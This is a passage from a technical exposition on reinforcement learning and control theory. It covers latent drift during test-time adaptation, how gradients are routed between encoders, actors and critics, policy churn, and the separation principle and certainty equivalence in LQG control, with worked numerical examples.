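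Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two linear layers. The second layer can undo any invertible change to the first layer's output, just as a matching controller can undo a transformation of the latent. In simulations, they let such a network drift at random among equivalent solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the first hidden layer soon became inaccurate, although the network computed the same function throughout. PAD's controller is like that decoder because it stays fixed while the representation it reads changes.

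Smaller turns do less damage, because the robot sees the result of each movement and can correct its course. If the latent has turned by an angle $\alpha$, each step in the example multiplies the distance to the target by

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.2\cos\alpha + 0.01}.$$

| Turn of the latent | Distance to the target after 50 steps, starting from 10 cm |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.05 cm |
| 30° | 0.12 cm |
| 60° | 0.95 cm |
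| 90° | 12.8 cm |

The arm keeps approaching the target until the turn reaches about 87 degrees. An engineer who checks only whether the arm reaches the target may not notice the drift until it is almost complete. A task that requires a precise path, such as steering around a glass, would fail much earlier.

### Why PAD usually did little harm

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that PAD has no explicit safeguard against such drift. They suggest that it did little harm because the encoder was continuing with an objective it had already learned alongside the reward, when the two were compatible, rather than learning a new task.

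The mathematics partly supports this explanation. Gradient descent moves the parameters in directions that reduce the loss, and turning the whole latent along with the head does not reduce it. Such turns can still arise from noise, such as the random crops, or as a side effect of adapting to something else.

One of the paper's smaller experiments also suggests that turning of the latent was not a serious problem in these runs. When the head is frozen, a turned latent makes its predictions worse, so training to reduce the loss turns the latent back. If turning had been a serious problem, the frozen head should have scored clearly higher than a head that kept learning. On the three tasks tested, the frozen head scored 452, 802 and 623, and the learning head scored 468, 797 and 630.

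The researchers also ran PAD in the unchanged training environments, and the average score fell on all nine tasks, by at most 6%. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, but if adaptation were equally likely to raise or lower each score, the probability of all nine falling would be only 1/512. Continued learning therefore probably lowers performance slightly when the environment stays the same.

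The second result, from a first-person maze, is much worse. An agent trained with the inverse-dynamics loss scored 585 in its training maze without adaptation and −416 with it. An agent that moved at random scored −868. Adaptation with this loss also lowered the score in all four altered mazes.

PAD worked with a different loss, which trains the head to predict which of four rotations an image has undergone. Adaptation then lowered the agent's score in the training maze from 729 to 681 but raised it in all four altered mazes. The total of 31 improvements includes these four but leaves out the failures with inverse dynamics.

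Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gradients of the self-supervised task must be closely enough related to the main task. We cannot tell from the scores whether the latent rotated, lost information or changed in some other way. But the failed agent had also learned its inverse-dynamics task alongside the reward, so continuing with an objective from training does not by itself make adaptation safe.

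### Stable behaviour with a drifting latent

Neuroscientists use the term representational drift for changes in brain activity that accompany stable behaviour. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) lists reports of it in rodents, songbirds, humans and zebrafish, but also exceptions, such as stable brain activity in bats that fly fixed routes.

Artificial networks can drift in the same way. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained a recurrent network on 18 tasks in sequence while replaying stored examples of earlier ones. Accuracy stayed at 95% or higher on almost every earlier task, but the correlation between the network's internal activity on the same trials at different times fell to 0.59 for the times furthest apart.

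*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports something similar in a network trained on computer code. Only 14% of the neurons that carried programming constructs such as loops at an earlier stage of training were still among the main carriers at the end. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's activations, identified the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of three stages.

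Neither result shows that a frozen controller would have kept working. Si and Qin trained the whole network, so its output layers could adjust as the internal activity changed. The probe's accuracy shows the information was still there, but a probe fitted at the first stage might not have decoded it at the last stage.

When Si and Qin reduced the drift by penalizing changes in the internal activity on the first task, the network learned later tasks less well. There is a similar trade-off in PAD, because the encoder has to change enough to handle new images while still producing a latent that the old controller can use.

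One could avoid this conflict by giving the controller an input that does not change when the latent turns. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a method developed for combining separately trained encoders and controllers. It represents each latent by its cosine similarity to the latents of a fixed set of anchor observations. If the encoder turns every latent by the same angle, the anchors' latents turn too and the similarities stay the same. However, Ricciardi and colleagues could not get agents to learn the simulated moon landing with this method.

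### Robots that adapt in use in 2026

Several newer methods avoid undetected rotations of the latent by training on a loss that depends on the actions. If the latent rotated, the actions would change, and so would the loss.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents SALT, a method that uses the movements a robot leaves unexecuted when it replaces one action chunk with the next. If the camera suddenly blurs, the unexecuted movements from the last chunk were still planned from a clear image. SALT trains the policy to match those movements. It adjusts a small set of parameters in the part of the network that generates actions, rather than in the image encoder.

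On ten simulated tasks with blur or fog, SALT raised the success rate of one robot model from 43.9% to 53.2%. When the researchers restored the original parameters at every new plan, the success rate was only 45.0%, so most of the gain depended on keeping earlier updates. On a real robot, the average share of each task completed rose from 0.49 to 0.61. SALT needs a clear view at the start and made almost no difference when the images were blurred from the beginning.

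Lee and colleagues also found that past updates change a policy's response to a given observation. They gave the same observation to policies that had stopped learning one, two or three plans earlier. Each produced actions closer to those for a clear image than the original policy did, and the policies updated more recently matched them more closely.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) adapts the policies of walking robots by reusing the critic from training, a network that estimates how good an action will be. The critic stays frozen while the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. This improved the walking of a real four-legged robot with a weight attached to one leg. The critic's estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so the method discourages the policy from relying on overconfident ones.

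A frozen controller can also help train an encoder if someone supplies the right actions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*, attached a new image encoder to a frozen action network and trained the encoder on demonstrations. The error passes back through the action network, so the encoder has to produce latents that this network can use. Even then, small changes to the image encoder worked better than large ones for precise tasks. This training happens before deployment, since a deployed robot usually has no demonstrator.

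*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses another difficulty, which is that an update changes the robot's next actions and therefore the data that would show whether the update was good. VANE makes each update on a copy while the old parameters continue to control the robot, and adopts the copy only if it predicts the next observations better. In one comparison, success was 67.5% both without adaptation and with immediate updates, and only slightly higher, at 69.0%, with checked updates. On a second robot, success with checked updates was sometimes slightly lower than without adaptation.

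### The defence that parameters are only more memory

One could object that PAD is still not fundamentally different from R2D2, because both store the past, R2D2 in a recurrent state and PAD in its parameters. If we count those parameters as part of the memory, PAD's encoder follows a fixed rule that includes the learning.

This defence is correct as mathematics. Let $M_t$ now also include any running averages kept by the optimiser, and let $\xi_t$ be the random numbers that select the crops. Then

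$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, \xi_t),$$

where $U$ is a fixed function. This is a recurrent update with a very large state. Once we fix the starting parameters and the random numbers, the history determines every action. If we average over the random numbers instead, with the same correction for past actions as in the Dreamer agents, we obtain an ordinary history policy. The agent is therefore equal to some history policy both on the history and in the closed loop, but not to any policy on the current observation alone.

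Some systems use parameters as memory deliberately. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) describes a group of methods that treat a set of "fast weights", parameters that change during use, as a recurrent state. A prominent example is the system that Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) present in *RoboTTT*. At each step, a small network $f_W$ inside the policy learns to associate one projection of the input, $K_t$, with another, $V_t$:

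$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla_W \lVert f_{W_{t-1}}(K_t) - V_t \rVert^2.$$

The policy then queries the updated network to retrieve the stored information. Every run starts from the same $W_0$. On three assembly tasks with a real robot, the average completion score was 79%, compared with 42% for a policy given only the current step and 56% for one with a recurrent memory that does not use gradient descent.

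The comparison with PAD exposes a weakness in the defence. The parameters are a memory in both systems, but only RoboTTT's controller has learned to use it. RoboTTT trains the rest of the policy while the fast weights are changing, so the policy learns to use whatever they store. PAD's controller never trains with an encoder that is adapting as it would in deployment, because before deployment the encoder follows a different objective that includes the reward.

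As with any memory, the history must go back to the last reset, which for PAD is the start of the episode. If a robot instead kept its updates for a year, a frame from January could affect an action in December.

### What it takes to reproduce an action

Calling the agent a history policy implies that we could reproduce its behaviour from a record of the history. For an agent that keeps learning, this record has to contain much more than the observations.

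| Agent | What is needed to reproduce one action |
|---|---|
| Fixed encoder without memory | Parameters and the current observation |
| Fixed recurrent encoder | Parameters and all observations and actions since the last reset |
| PAD | Starting parameters and optimiser state, all observations and actions since the last reset, the random crops, and the exact learning rule |

If the controller chooses at random, its random numbers belong in the record too.

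The observations must also be in the right order. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and each update moves it halfway towards a target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the parameter moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If the targets are 0 and then 1, it stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5.

The learning rule includes every setting that affects an update, such as the learning rate and the number of gradient steps. SALT starts learning only when the image changes by more than a set threshold, so a replay also needs that threshold. The walking robots of Alfarra and colleagues store past observations in a limited memory, keep those the critic rates lowest, and draw random batches from them at regular intervals. Their controller is deterministic, but two robots with identical records can still diverge if they draw different batches.

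Even a complete record may not be enough for an exact replay. Processors that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and thousands of updates can magnify the resulting differences. It is simpler to save the parameters at every step, so that an engineer can reproduce each action without repeating the learning. However, this takes a lot of storage and does not show how the agent would have learned from different observations.

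### What a test of a saved checkpoint covers

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's parameters. When an engineer tests a checkpoint with learning switched off, the result applies to the agent as saved. For PAD, the result holds only at the start of an episode, before the first update. For SALT, it holds until the image changes enough to trigger learning.

Testing the checkpoint can greatly overestimate how well an agent performs once it starts learning in use. In the training maze, the checkpoint would have scored 585, but the same agent scored −416 when it was allowed to learn. The test can also underestimate performance. In the colour tests on Walker walk, the checkpoint scores 406 and the adapting agent scores 468.

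A better test leaves learning on and runs whole episodes in many different conditions. If the parameters are reset to their starting values after each episode, every test episode is a fair sample of what the agent will do in those conditions. Otherwise, the engineer has to test sequences of episodes, and an agent that runs for longer than the longest test sequence may still reach parameters that no test has covered.

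Designers can reduce this problem by limiting how far the parameters can move. SALT keeps each adjustable parameter within a fixed range and restores all of them at the start of every episode. An engineer can then search that range for harmful settings before deployment. Even a small range can allow a large change in behaviour, however, because a slight difference in one movement can decide whether a robot grasps a cup or knocks it over.

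## Encoders trained by the controller: SAC with an autoencoder

PAD keeps its controller frozen while the encoder learns. In ordinary training both learn at once, and the controller can influence the encoder directly, through gradients that change the encoder's parameters, and indirectly, through actions that determine which observations the encoder learns from. When training stops, a memoryless encoder and controller still form one policy on raw observations. But the split affects how the agent learns, so two agents that compute the same function now can differ after one more training step.

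### Equal policies that learn at different speeds

Suppose that the observation $o$ is a single number. The encoder multiplies it by $w$ and the controller multiplies the result by $k$:

$$z = w o, \qquad a = k z = g o, \qquad g = w k.$$

An agent with $w = 1$ and $k = 1$ has a gain $g$ of 1, and so does an agent with $w = 10$ and $k = 0.1$. They take the same action for every observation, so we can't tell them apart by their actions.

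Let $L(g)$ be the training loss and $L'$ its slope at the current gain. By the chain rule, the slope is $L'k$ with respect to $w$ and $L'w$ with respect to $k$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives the new gain

$$(w - \eta L' k)(k - \eta L' w) = g - \eta L'(w^2 + k^2) + \eta^2 L'^2 g.$$

A policy whose only parameter is $g$ would move to $g - \eta L'$. When $\eta$ is small, the last term hardly matters, and the two-part agent moves $w^2 + k^2$ times as far. If the encoder is frozen, only $k$ changes and the factor is $w^2$.

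| Agent | Gain | Speed when both parts learn | Speed with a frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$, $k = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $w = 10$, $k = 0.1$ | 1 | 100.01 | 100 |
| $w = 0.1$, $k = 10$ | 1 | 100.01 | 0.01 |

Freezing the encoder barely affects the second agent but makes the third learn about 10,000 times more slowly.

Suppose the right gain is 2 and the loss is $(g-2)^2/2$. With $\eta = 0.01$, one step takes the first agent from 1 to 1.02 and the second from 1 to 2.00. With $\eta = 0.03$, the first agent still approaches 2 smoothly, but the second jumps to 4, then to −2, and its error keeps doubling. So two agents that start with identical behavior can differ in whether they converge at a given learning rate.

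The difference persists during training. With small steps, $w^2$ and $k^2$ change by equal amounts, so $w^2 - k^2$ stays constant. When both agents reach a gain of 2, their factors are 4 and about 100.07. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, reduces the difference but does not eliminate it. Its first step changes $w$ and $k$ by the same amount, so the gain changes in proportion to $w + k$, which is 2 for the first agent and 10.1 for the second.

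### Soft actor-critic with a shared encoder

In a real agent, several conflicting losses may train the encoder. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known early study of this problem. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that also underlies SMAC. SAC trains the controller, called the actor, with the help of a critic, which estimates the future reward $Q(z, a)$ of taking action $a$ when the latent is $z$.

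The critic learns from stored experience. If action $a$ led to reward $r$ and the next latent $z'$, its loss is the squared difference between $Q(z, a)$ and

$$r + \gamma\big(\bar Q(z', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid z')\big),$$

where $a'$ is an action that the actor would take next, and $\bar Q$ is a copy of the critic that follows it slowly. The term with $\alpha$ is SAC's bonus for varied actions. The actor's loss is

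$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid z) - Q(z, a),$$

so the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly while keeping some randomness.

The observation was a stack of three images. Yarats and colleagues compared SAC on these images with SAC on the true positions and velocities of the simulated body. They also included PlaNet in the comparison, whose encoder learns from the images as well as the reward. The maximum score was 1,000.

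| Task | SAC on images | SAC on the true state | PlaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 33 | 974 | 949 |
| Reacher easy | 121 | 953 | 949 |
| Cheetah run | 366 | 836 | 701 |
| Cartpole swingup | 758 | 860 | 802 |

The same algorithm solves the walking task when given the state but fails when it has to infer the state from images. The reward alone was a poor signal for training the encoder.

### Which gradients reach the encoder

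Yarats and colleagues first added a variational autoencoder, which combines an encoder that samples its latent with a decoder that reconstructs the image from that latent. They trained it separately from the actor and critic, so it received no gradients from either. This helped, but did not close the gap to SAC on the true state.

Next they trained everything together, letting gradients from the reconstruction loss, the critic and the actor reach the encoder. Training became unstable, and the results were worse than with separate training. They traced this to noise in the sampled latent and to the actor's gradient. Reducing the noise improved performance, and blocking the actor's gradient improved it further. They published these comparisons as learning curves from ten training runs per setting, without final scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

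When the actor and critic share an encoder, the actor's gradient disrupts the critic's value estimates by changing the features they depend on. In the gain example, suppose the critic estimates the value as $5z$. At $o = 1$ and $w = 1$, the estimate is 5. If the actor then raises its gain by increasing $w$ to 1.1, the estimate becomes 5.5, although the rewards have not changed. The critic then has to correct this error, and its correction may push $w$ back down.

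The final method, SAC+AE, has a deterministic encoder. The reconstruction loss and the critic's loss both train its convolutional layers, but the actor's gradient does not reach them. The actor and critic each have their own additional layer that turns the shared convolutional features into a 50-number latent, and the actor's gradient does train the actor's layer. For learning, the boundary between encoder and controller therefore lies one layer before the latent.

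SAC+AE also refreshes its slow copy of the encoder faster than the rest of the slow critic. Each refresh moves the encoder copy 5% of the way to the current parameters, and the other layers 1%. The copy therefore absorbs half of a sudden change in the encoder after about 14 refreshes instead of 69, which limits how stale the latents used to compute the critic's targets can become.

With these changes, SAC+AE matched PlaNet on the six tasks tested. On Cheetah run, a linear map could recover the body's positions and velocities almost perfectly from SAC+AE's latent, but not from the latent of SAC without reconstruction. An encoder trained on walking also gave new agents a strong start on standing and running, so parts of it were reusable with other controllers. But those agents kept training the encoder through their critics, so the test does not show that a fixed encoder would have been enough.

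### Blocking the critic instead

Some later systems follow the same rule. *RAPID* (2025), a method for drone navigation, lets only the critic's optimiser update the convolutional layers that the actor and critic share, and also keeps the reconstruction loss. In *PAMD* (2026), the encoder learns from the critic and from a loss designed to shape the latent. Neither paper tests this arrangement against the alternatives.

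Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, using only the actor's gradient to train a Transformer that the actor and critic shared to read recent observations. The agent did about as well as one with two separate Transformers. When the critic's gradient also reached the shared Transformer, both gradients grew to extreme values and performance collapsed.

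Yarats and colleagues and Kachaev and colleagues both found trouble when the actor and critic trained the same encoder together, so they agree on the main point even though their results seem to conflict. Kachaev and colleagues did not try an encoder trained only by the critic. They also ran each agent just three times, and their comparison used numerical measurements rather than images, so the encoder had less to learn.

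Part of the disagreement comes from what the critic receives. In simulation, the critic can use the true state of the world, because the agent doesn't need the critic after training. In *Echo* (2026), the critic receives this state, and the actor's gradient, which passes back through the critic's estimate, trains the image encoder. The critic's own loss is then of little use for training the encoder.

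*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to an encoder with memory. A simulated drone chases another that often leaves its camera's view. The critic receives the true state $s_t$ and the actor's recurrent state $z_t$, but only the actor's gradient trains the recurrent encoder.

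Louette and colleagues prove that the pair $(s_t, z_t)$ gives this critic enough information, even though the recurrent state $z_t$ may have lost much of the history. The next action depends on the history only through $z_t$. The next state of the world depends on $s_t$ and that action, and the next observation depends on the next state. The encoder then computes $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$, the action and the new observation. The pair therefore determines the probabilities of everything that follows, including the rewards. The proof fails without $s_t$, because two histories with the same $z_t$ can end in different states.

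In 20 training runs of each version in each arena, this critic did at least as well as one with its own recurrent encoder, and learned faster. The experiment supports sharing the memory, but it doesn't test the effect of blocking the gradient, because no version let the critic train the actor's encoder.

A critic may also fail to train an encoder even when nothing blocks it. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robot arms receive images and measurements of their own joints. A critic trained only on its usual loss predicted value mainly from the joint measurements and largely ignored the images, so its encoder was little better than a random one. SAC+AE received no joint measurements, so its critic could not rely on them in place of the images.

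### Why one latent may not suit both

The actor and critic can conflict even when their gradients are stable, because they need different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The run ends early if the agent accepts a defective part.

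The smallest latent that lets the actor choose well has two values, one for good parts and one for defective parts. The critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how many parts remain. A latent that contains only this number is enough for the critic, but it merges good and defective parts. By the condition from the four-observation example, no controller can then reproduce the right policy, and the best available policy is to reject every part.

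A larger latent could contain both kinds of information, but a network with limited capacity may not learn both. Garcin and colleagues compared shared and separate encoders on 16 video games. On their measure, the separate actor's latent made it 23% easier than a shared latent did to identify which action the agent had taken between two frames, while the separate critic's latent made it 48% harder. The critic's latent also contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was playing, and the actor's contained 20% less, which should help the actor on new levels. The advantage of separate encoders did not come from size, because they also beat a shared design with four times as many parameters.

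The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may predict value well but be poor for improving the policy. It also warns that the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training if the actor's loss dominates.

### Stopping the gradient in large robot models

Robot models built on vision-language models have a similar problem, even though no critic is involved. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies models that attach a new network, the action expert, to a vision-language model pretrained on web data. The vision-language model acts as the encoder and the action expert as the controller.

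The action expert starts with random parameters, so its early gradients are of little use for training the encoder. Driess and colleagues found that these gradients slowed training and made the robot worse at following language instructions. One robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Freezing the encoder reduced success to 0%, because the encoder had never learned from robot data.

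Their remedy, knowledge insulation, stops the action expert's gradient from reaching the encoder. The encoder instead learns about actions during training by predicting the movements in the demonstrations that the controller also learns from. It predicts them as a sequence of discrete symbols, much as a language model predicts words.

The block is a stop-gradient operation, which *FineART* (2026) defines as

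$$\mathrm{sg}(x) = x, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{sg}(x)}{\partial x} = 0.$$

A stop-gradient passes the latent on unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients, so inserting one doesn't change any action the agent would take now. In the gain example, $a = k \cdot \mathrm{sg}(wo)$ is the same policy as $a = kwo$, but the action loss now changes the gain $w^2$ times as fast as it would change a single-parameter gain, instead of $w^2 + k^2$ times as fast.

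The method is still in use, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it as a refinement that applies across several types of robot model. *LabVLA* (2026), which presents a system for laboratory robots, found that training the vision-language model directly on the action expert's loss made the model's features less reliable. This is consistent with the choice of Yarats and colleagues to keep the controller's loss from training the encoder and to use another loss instead. But the reasons differ, since Driess and colleagues were protecting existing knowledge from an untrained network, while SAC+AE learned everything from scratch.

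### The controller chooses the training data

Even when no gradients from the controller reach the encoder, the encoder still depends on the controller, whose actions determine which observations are used for training. Suppose an observation gives a gripper's sideways position and height, and a linear encoder compresses these two numbers into one. The encoder is trained only to reconstruct the observation, so it does best by keeping whatever varies most.

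If the controller moves the gripper mostly sideways, the variance might be 9 for the sideways position and 1 for the height, with no correlation between them. The encoder then keeps the sideways position and discards the height. A controller that moved mostly up and down would produce an encoder that does the opposite. The effect can reinforce itself, because a controller that cannot detect height may never make the vertical movements from which the encoder would learn to keep it.

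Ha and Schmidhuber trained their image encoder and memory on runs by a player that moved at random, which was enough for their simple games. For harder environments, where a random player would never reach most situations, they proposed a repeating cycle in which the current controller acts in the real environment, the world model trains on the new recordings, and the controller then trains in the improved model.

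Similarly, the controller's policy gradient in DreamerV3 does not change the world model, but the controller's actions produce the observations on which the world model, including the encoder, trains. The controller in Dreamer 4 has no such influence when the world model learns only from existing recordings, because the controller did not help collect them.

Yarats and colleagues saw signs of this effect when they trained the autoencoder separately from the controller. The controller performed worst when they trained the autoencoder once on a random policy's images and then froze it. It performed better the more often they retrained the autoencoder during learning, although no gradients passed between the two. Newer data probably helped, but the autoencoder also received more training, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

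Garcin and colleagues provide stronger evidence from agents whose actor and critic have separate encoders. In these agents, the critic affects the actor only through the estimates used to decide which actions to encourage. Even so, the actor's encoder contained 37% more information about future reward than a shared encoder did. Changing the critic's training objective also changed what information the actor's encoder contained.

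Either the actor's encoder had become better at extracting this information, or the critic had led the agent to situations where the observations contained more of it. To find out which, the researchers divided the information in the latent by the information available in the observations. This fraction did not change significantly, which suggests that the observations contained more of the information. The critic's influence was often harmful, and some objectives that improved its predictions made the agent play worse.

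### How much one update changes the actions

The controller's choices can change very quickly during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured the change between policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in a state $s$ as

$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \lvert \pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s) \rvert.$$

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is 1 if the action changes and 0 if it stays the same. Its average over states from the replay buffer is the fraction of those states in which the agent would now act differently.

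On Atari games, a single update changed the chosen action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, an agent without recurrent memory, and in about 6% for a variant of R2D2. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. At that rate, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its action in each state about a million times.

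Much of this change does not improve the policy. In Pong, the action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped rising. Each DoubleDQN update used 32 recorded steps, so most of the changes occurred in states that were not in the batch. An update to shared layers can alter the latents of many observations, and a small shift in the Q-values is enough to change the action when two actions have similar values.

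To test whether changing data caused the churn, the researchers fixed the data distribution partway through training. The churn continued at a similar level. It also continued when they replaced the moving targets with the rewards that followed. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. A linear controller on a frozen encoder is such a function, so much of the churn probably depends on training the layers below the controller.

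These rates apply to agents that choose from a short list of actions. The actor in SAC+AE outputs continuous movements, so a small change in its parameters can alter a movement slightly rather than switch to a different action.

Churn also affects the data the agent collects. When Schaul and colleagues removed DoubleDQN's deliberate random actions after the start of training, it still learned well in many games, because its constantly changing policy produced enough variety. When they also made it act with a copy of the network that stayed fixed for 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates, performance collapsed in most games. Keeping a controller steady while it gathers experience can therefore give the encoder too narrow a range of observations to learn from.

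## When encoder and controller can be designed apart: results from control theory

In SAC+AE and similar agents, the encoder and the controller can disrupt each other when they learn together. It would be simpler to build the best encoder first, and then the best controller for its latent. Since the 1960s, control theorists have studied when engineers can do this without losing performance. In their terms, the encoder is an estimator and the latent is its estimate of the hidden state of the world.

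### Linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost

Separate design works in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. Suppose that an agent has to keep a cart near the middle of a track. The cart's position $x_t$ and the observation $o_t$ follow

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w_t, \qquad o_t = x_t + v_t.$$

The action $a_t$ moves the cart, $w_t$ is a random disturbance with variance $D$, and $v_t$ is sensor noise with variance $N$. Both follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Each step adds a penalty of $x_t^2 + \rho a_t^2$, which grows with distance from the middle and with larger movements.

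The best estimator for this problem is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate $\hat x_t$ of the position and a variance $P_t$ that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Before each observation, the filter predicts

$$\hat x_t^- = \hat x_{t-1} + a_{t-1}, \qquad P_t^- = P_{t-1} + D.$$

It then uses the observation to correct the prediction:

$$\hat x_t = \hat x_t^- + \frac{P_t^-}{P_t^- + N}\,(o_t - \hat x_t^-), \qquad P_t = \frac{P_t^- N}{P_t^- + N}.$$

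The action affects the predicted position but appears in neither formula for the variance. If the predicted variance and the noise variance are both 1, $P_t$ becomes 0.5 whatever the agent does. An engineer could calculate every future variance before the run begins.

For this reason, the controller can ignore its own uncertainty. Given the history, the expected cost of the last action and the position it leads to is

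$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t + a_t + w_t)^2 + \rho a_t^2\big] = (\hat x_t + a_t)^2 + \rho a_t^2 + P_t + D.$$

The best action is $a_t = -\hat x_t/(1+\rho)$. An agent that knew the position exactly would use the same rule, with $x_t$ in place of $\hat x_t$. The uncertainty $P_t$ adds a fixed amount to the cost, so it does not change the choice. Earlier actions use a different multiplier, but the same argument applies because no action can change a later variance.

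The best controller treats the estimated state as if it were the true one, a property called certainty equivalence. This leads to the separation principle for LQG problems. An engineer can design the filter from the model of the cart and its noise, design the controller as if the position were known, and connect the two. No other history policy has a lower expected cost.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this conclusion needs its own proof, because an estimate that minimises estimation error need not minimise the cost of control. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), some early proofs had a gap because they did not account for nonlinear controllers, which can make the state non-Gaussian. Separate design also requires a model. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic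 Gaussian Control* (2026) studies the harder case in which the engineer doesn't know the dynamics, the costs or the noise levels and has to learn from data.

A weaker form of separation holds for many more problems. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes an estimator that passes the whole belief state to a controller designed to use it. This loses nothing, even in nonlinear problems, provided that the agent keeps all its past information. In LQG problems, the controller needs only the estimate, because the belief state is a bell curve whose width follows a fixed schedule.

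### When the action changes what the agent knows

Now suppose that a robot needs to know the width of a slot, and that its prior variance for the width is 1. From across the room, its camera measures the width with noise variance 1, and the Kalman formula gives

$$\frac{1 \times 1}{1 + 1} = 0.5.$$

If the robot first moves closer, the noise variance falls to 0.25 and the result is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.2.$$

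The filter works as before, but the robot's movement now determines how much the robot learns. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, say that an action has a dual effect if it affects both the state and the uncertainty about it. The belief state is still policy-independent because it depends only on the history, which now includes a movement that made the observation more accurate.

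In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) shows that a small departure from the LQG problem is enough to make an agent's actions affect how much it learns. The dynamics are still linear and all noise is still Gaussian, but the variance of the observation noise is $1 + x^2$ at position $x$, so the sensor is less accurate far from zero. With a predicted variance of 2, an agent that stays at 0 gives the new observation a weight of 2/3 in its correction, while one that moves to 2 gives it a weight of only 2/7 and learns about a third as much. Corva's filter is approximate because it calculates the noise at the predicted position rather than averaging over all possible positions.

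The separated LQG controller doesn't account for such differences. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) proves that this controller is also suboptimal in a related problem with bilinear terms, which are products of variables. Engineers often handle nonlinear problems by repeatedly approximating them with linear ones around the current estimate. In the bilinear problem, this procedure stops after one step and returns the same suboptimal controller.

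### Two doors

A simple example shows how much a controller can lose by treating its estimate as true. A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent receives a reward of 1 for opening the right door and −1 for opening the wrong one. It may first look behind one door, which reveals where the prize is but reduces its reward by 0.1.

Suppose that the encoder reports the more likely door, and reports "left" if the two are equally likely. A controller that takes this report as true has no reason to accept the penalty for looking, because it treats the prize's location as known. When the doors are equally likely, it opens the left one, is right half the time and gets an average reward of 0. A controller that uses the belief state instead can take the even odds into account, so it looks first and gets $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.

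If the more likely door has probability $p$, guessing earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average.

| Probability of the more likely door | Average reward for guessing | Reward for looking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The agent should look whenever $p$ is below 0.95. The encoder outputs "left" whether $p$ is 0.50 or 0.99, although the two cases require different actions. A better estimator wouldn't help, because none can pick the correct door more than half the time before the agent looks.

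By the unrolling argument, the encoder and the certainty-equivalent controller still form a policy on the history. The policy is poor, partly because of the latent and partly because the engineer designed the controller as if the latent were always right.

We can measure the two faults separately by keeping the latent and designing a controller for it that accounts for "left" being possibly only a guess. This controller can't look every time it reads "left", because it would keep looking forever when the prize is on the left. The best fixed rule is to open the right door on "right", and on "left" to look about 77% of the time and otherwise open the left door. This rule earns about 0.56 on average, so designing the controller for the actual latent recovers more than half of the lost reward. Recovering the remaining 0.34 requires more information, such as the belief state or a clock that indicates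 whether the controller has already looked.

### Caution and probing

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a less artificial version of this failure. Their agent doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the world. The state follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.7\,x_t + b\,a_t + 3.5 + \text{noise},$$

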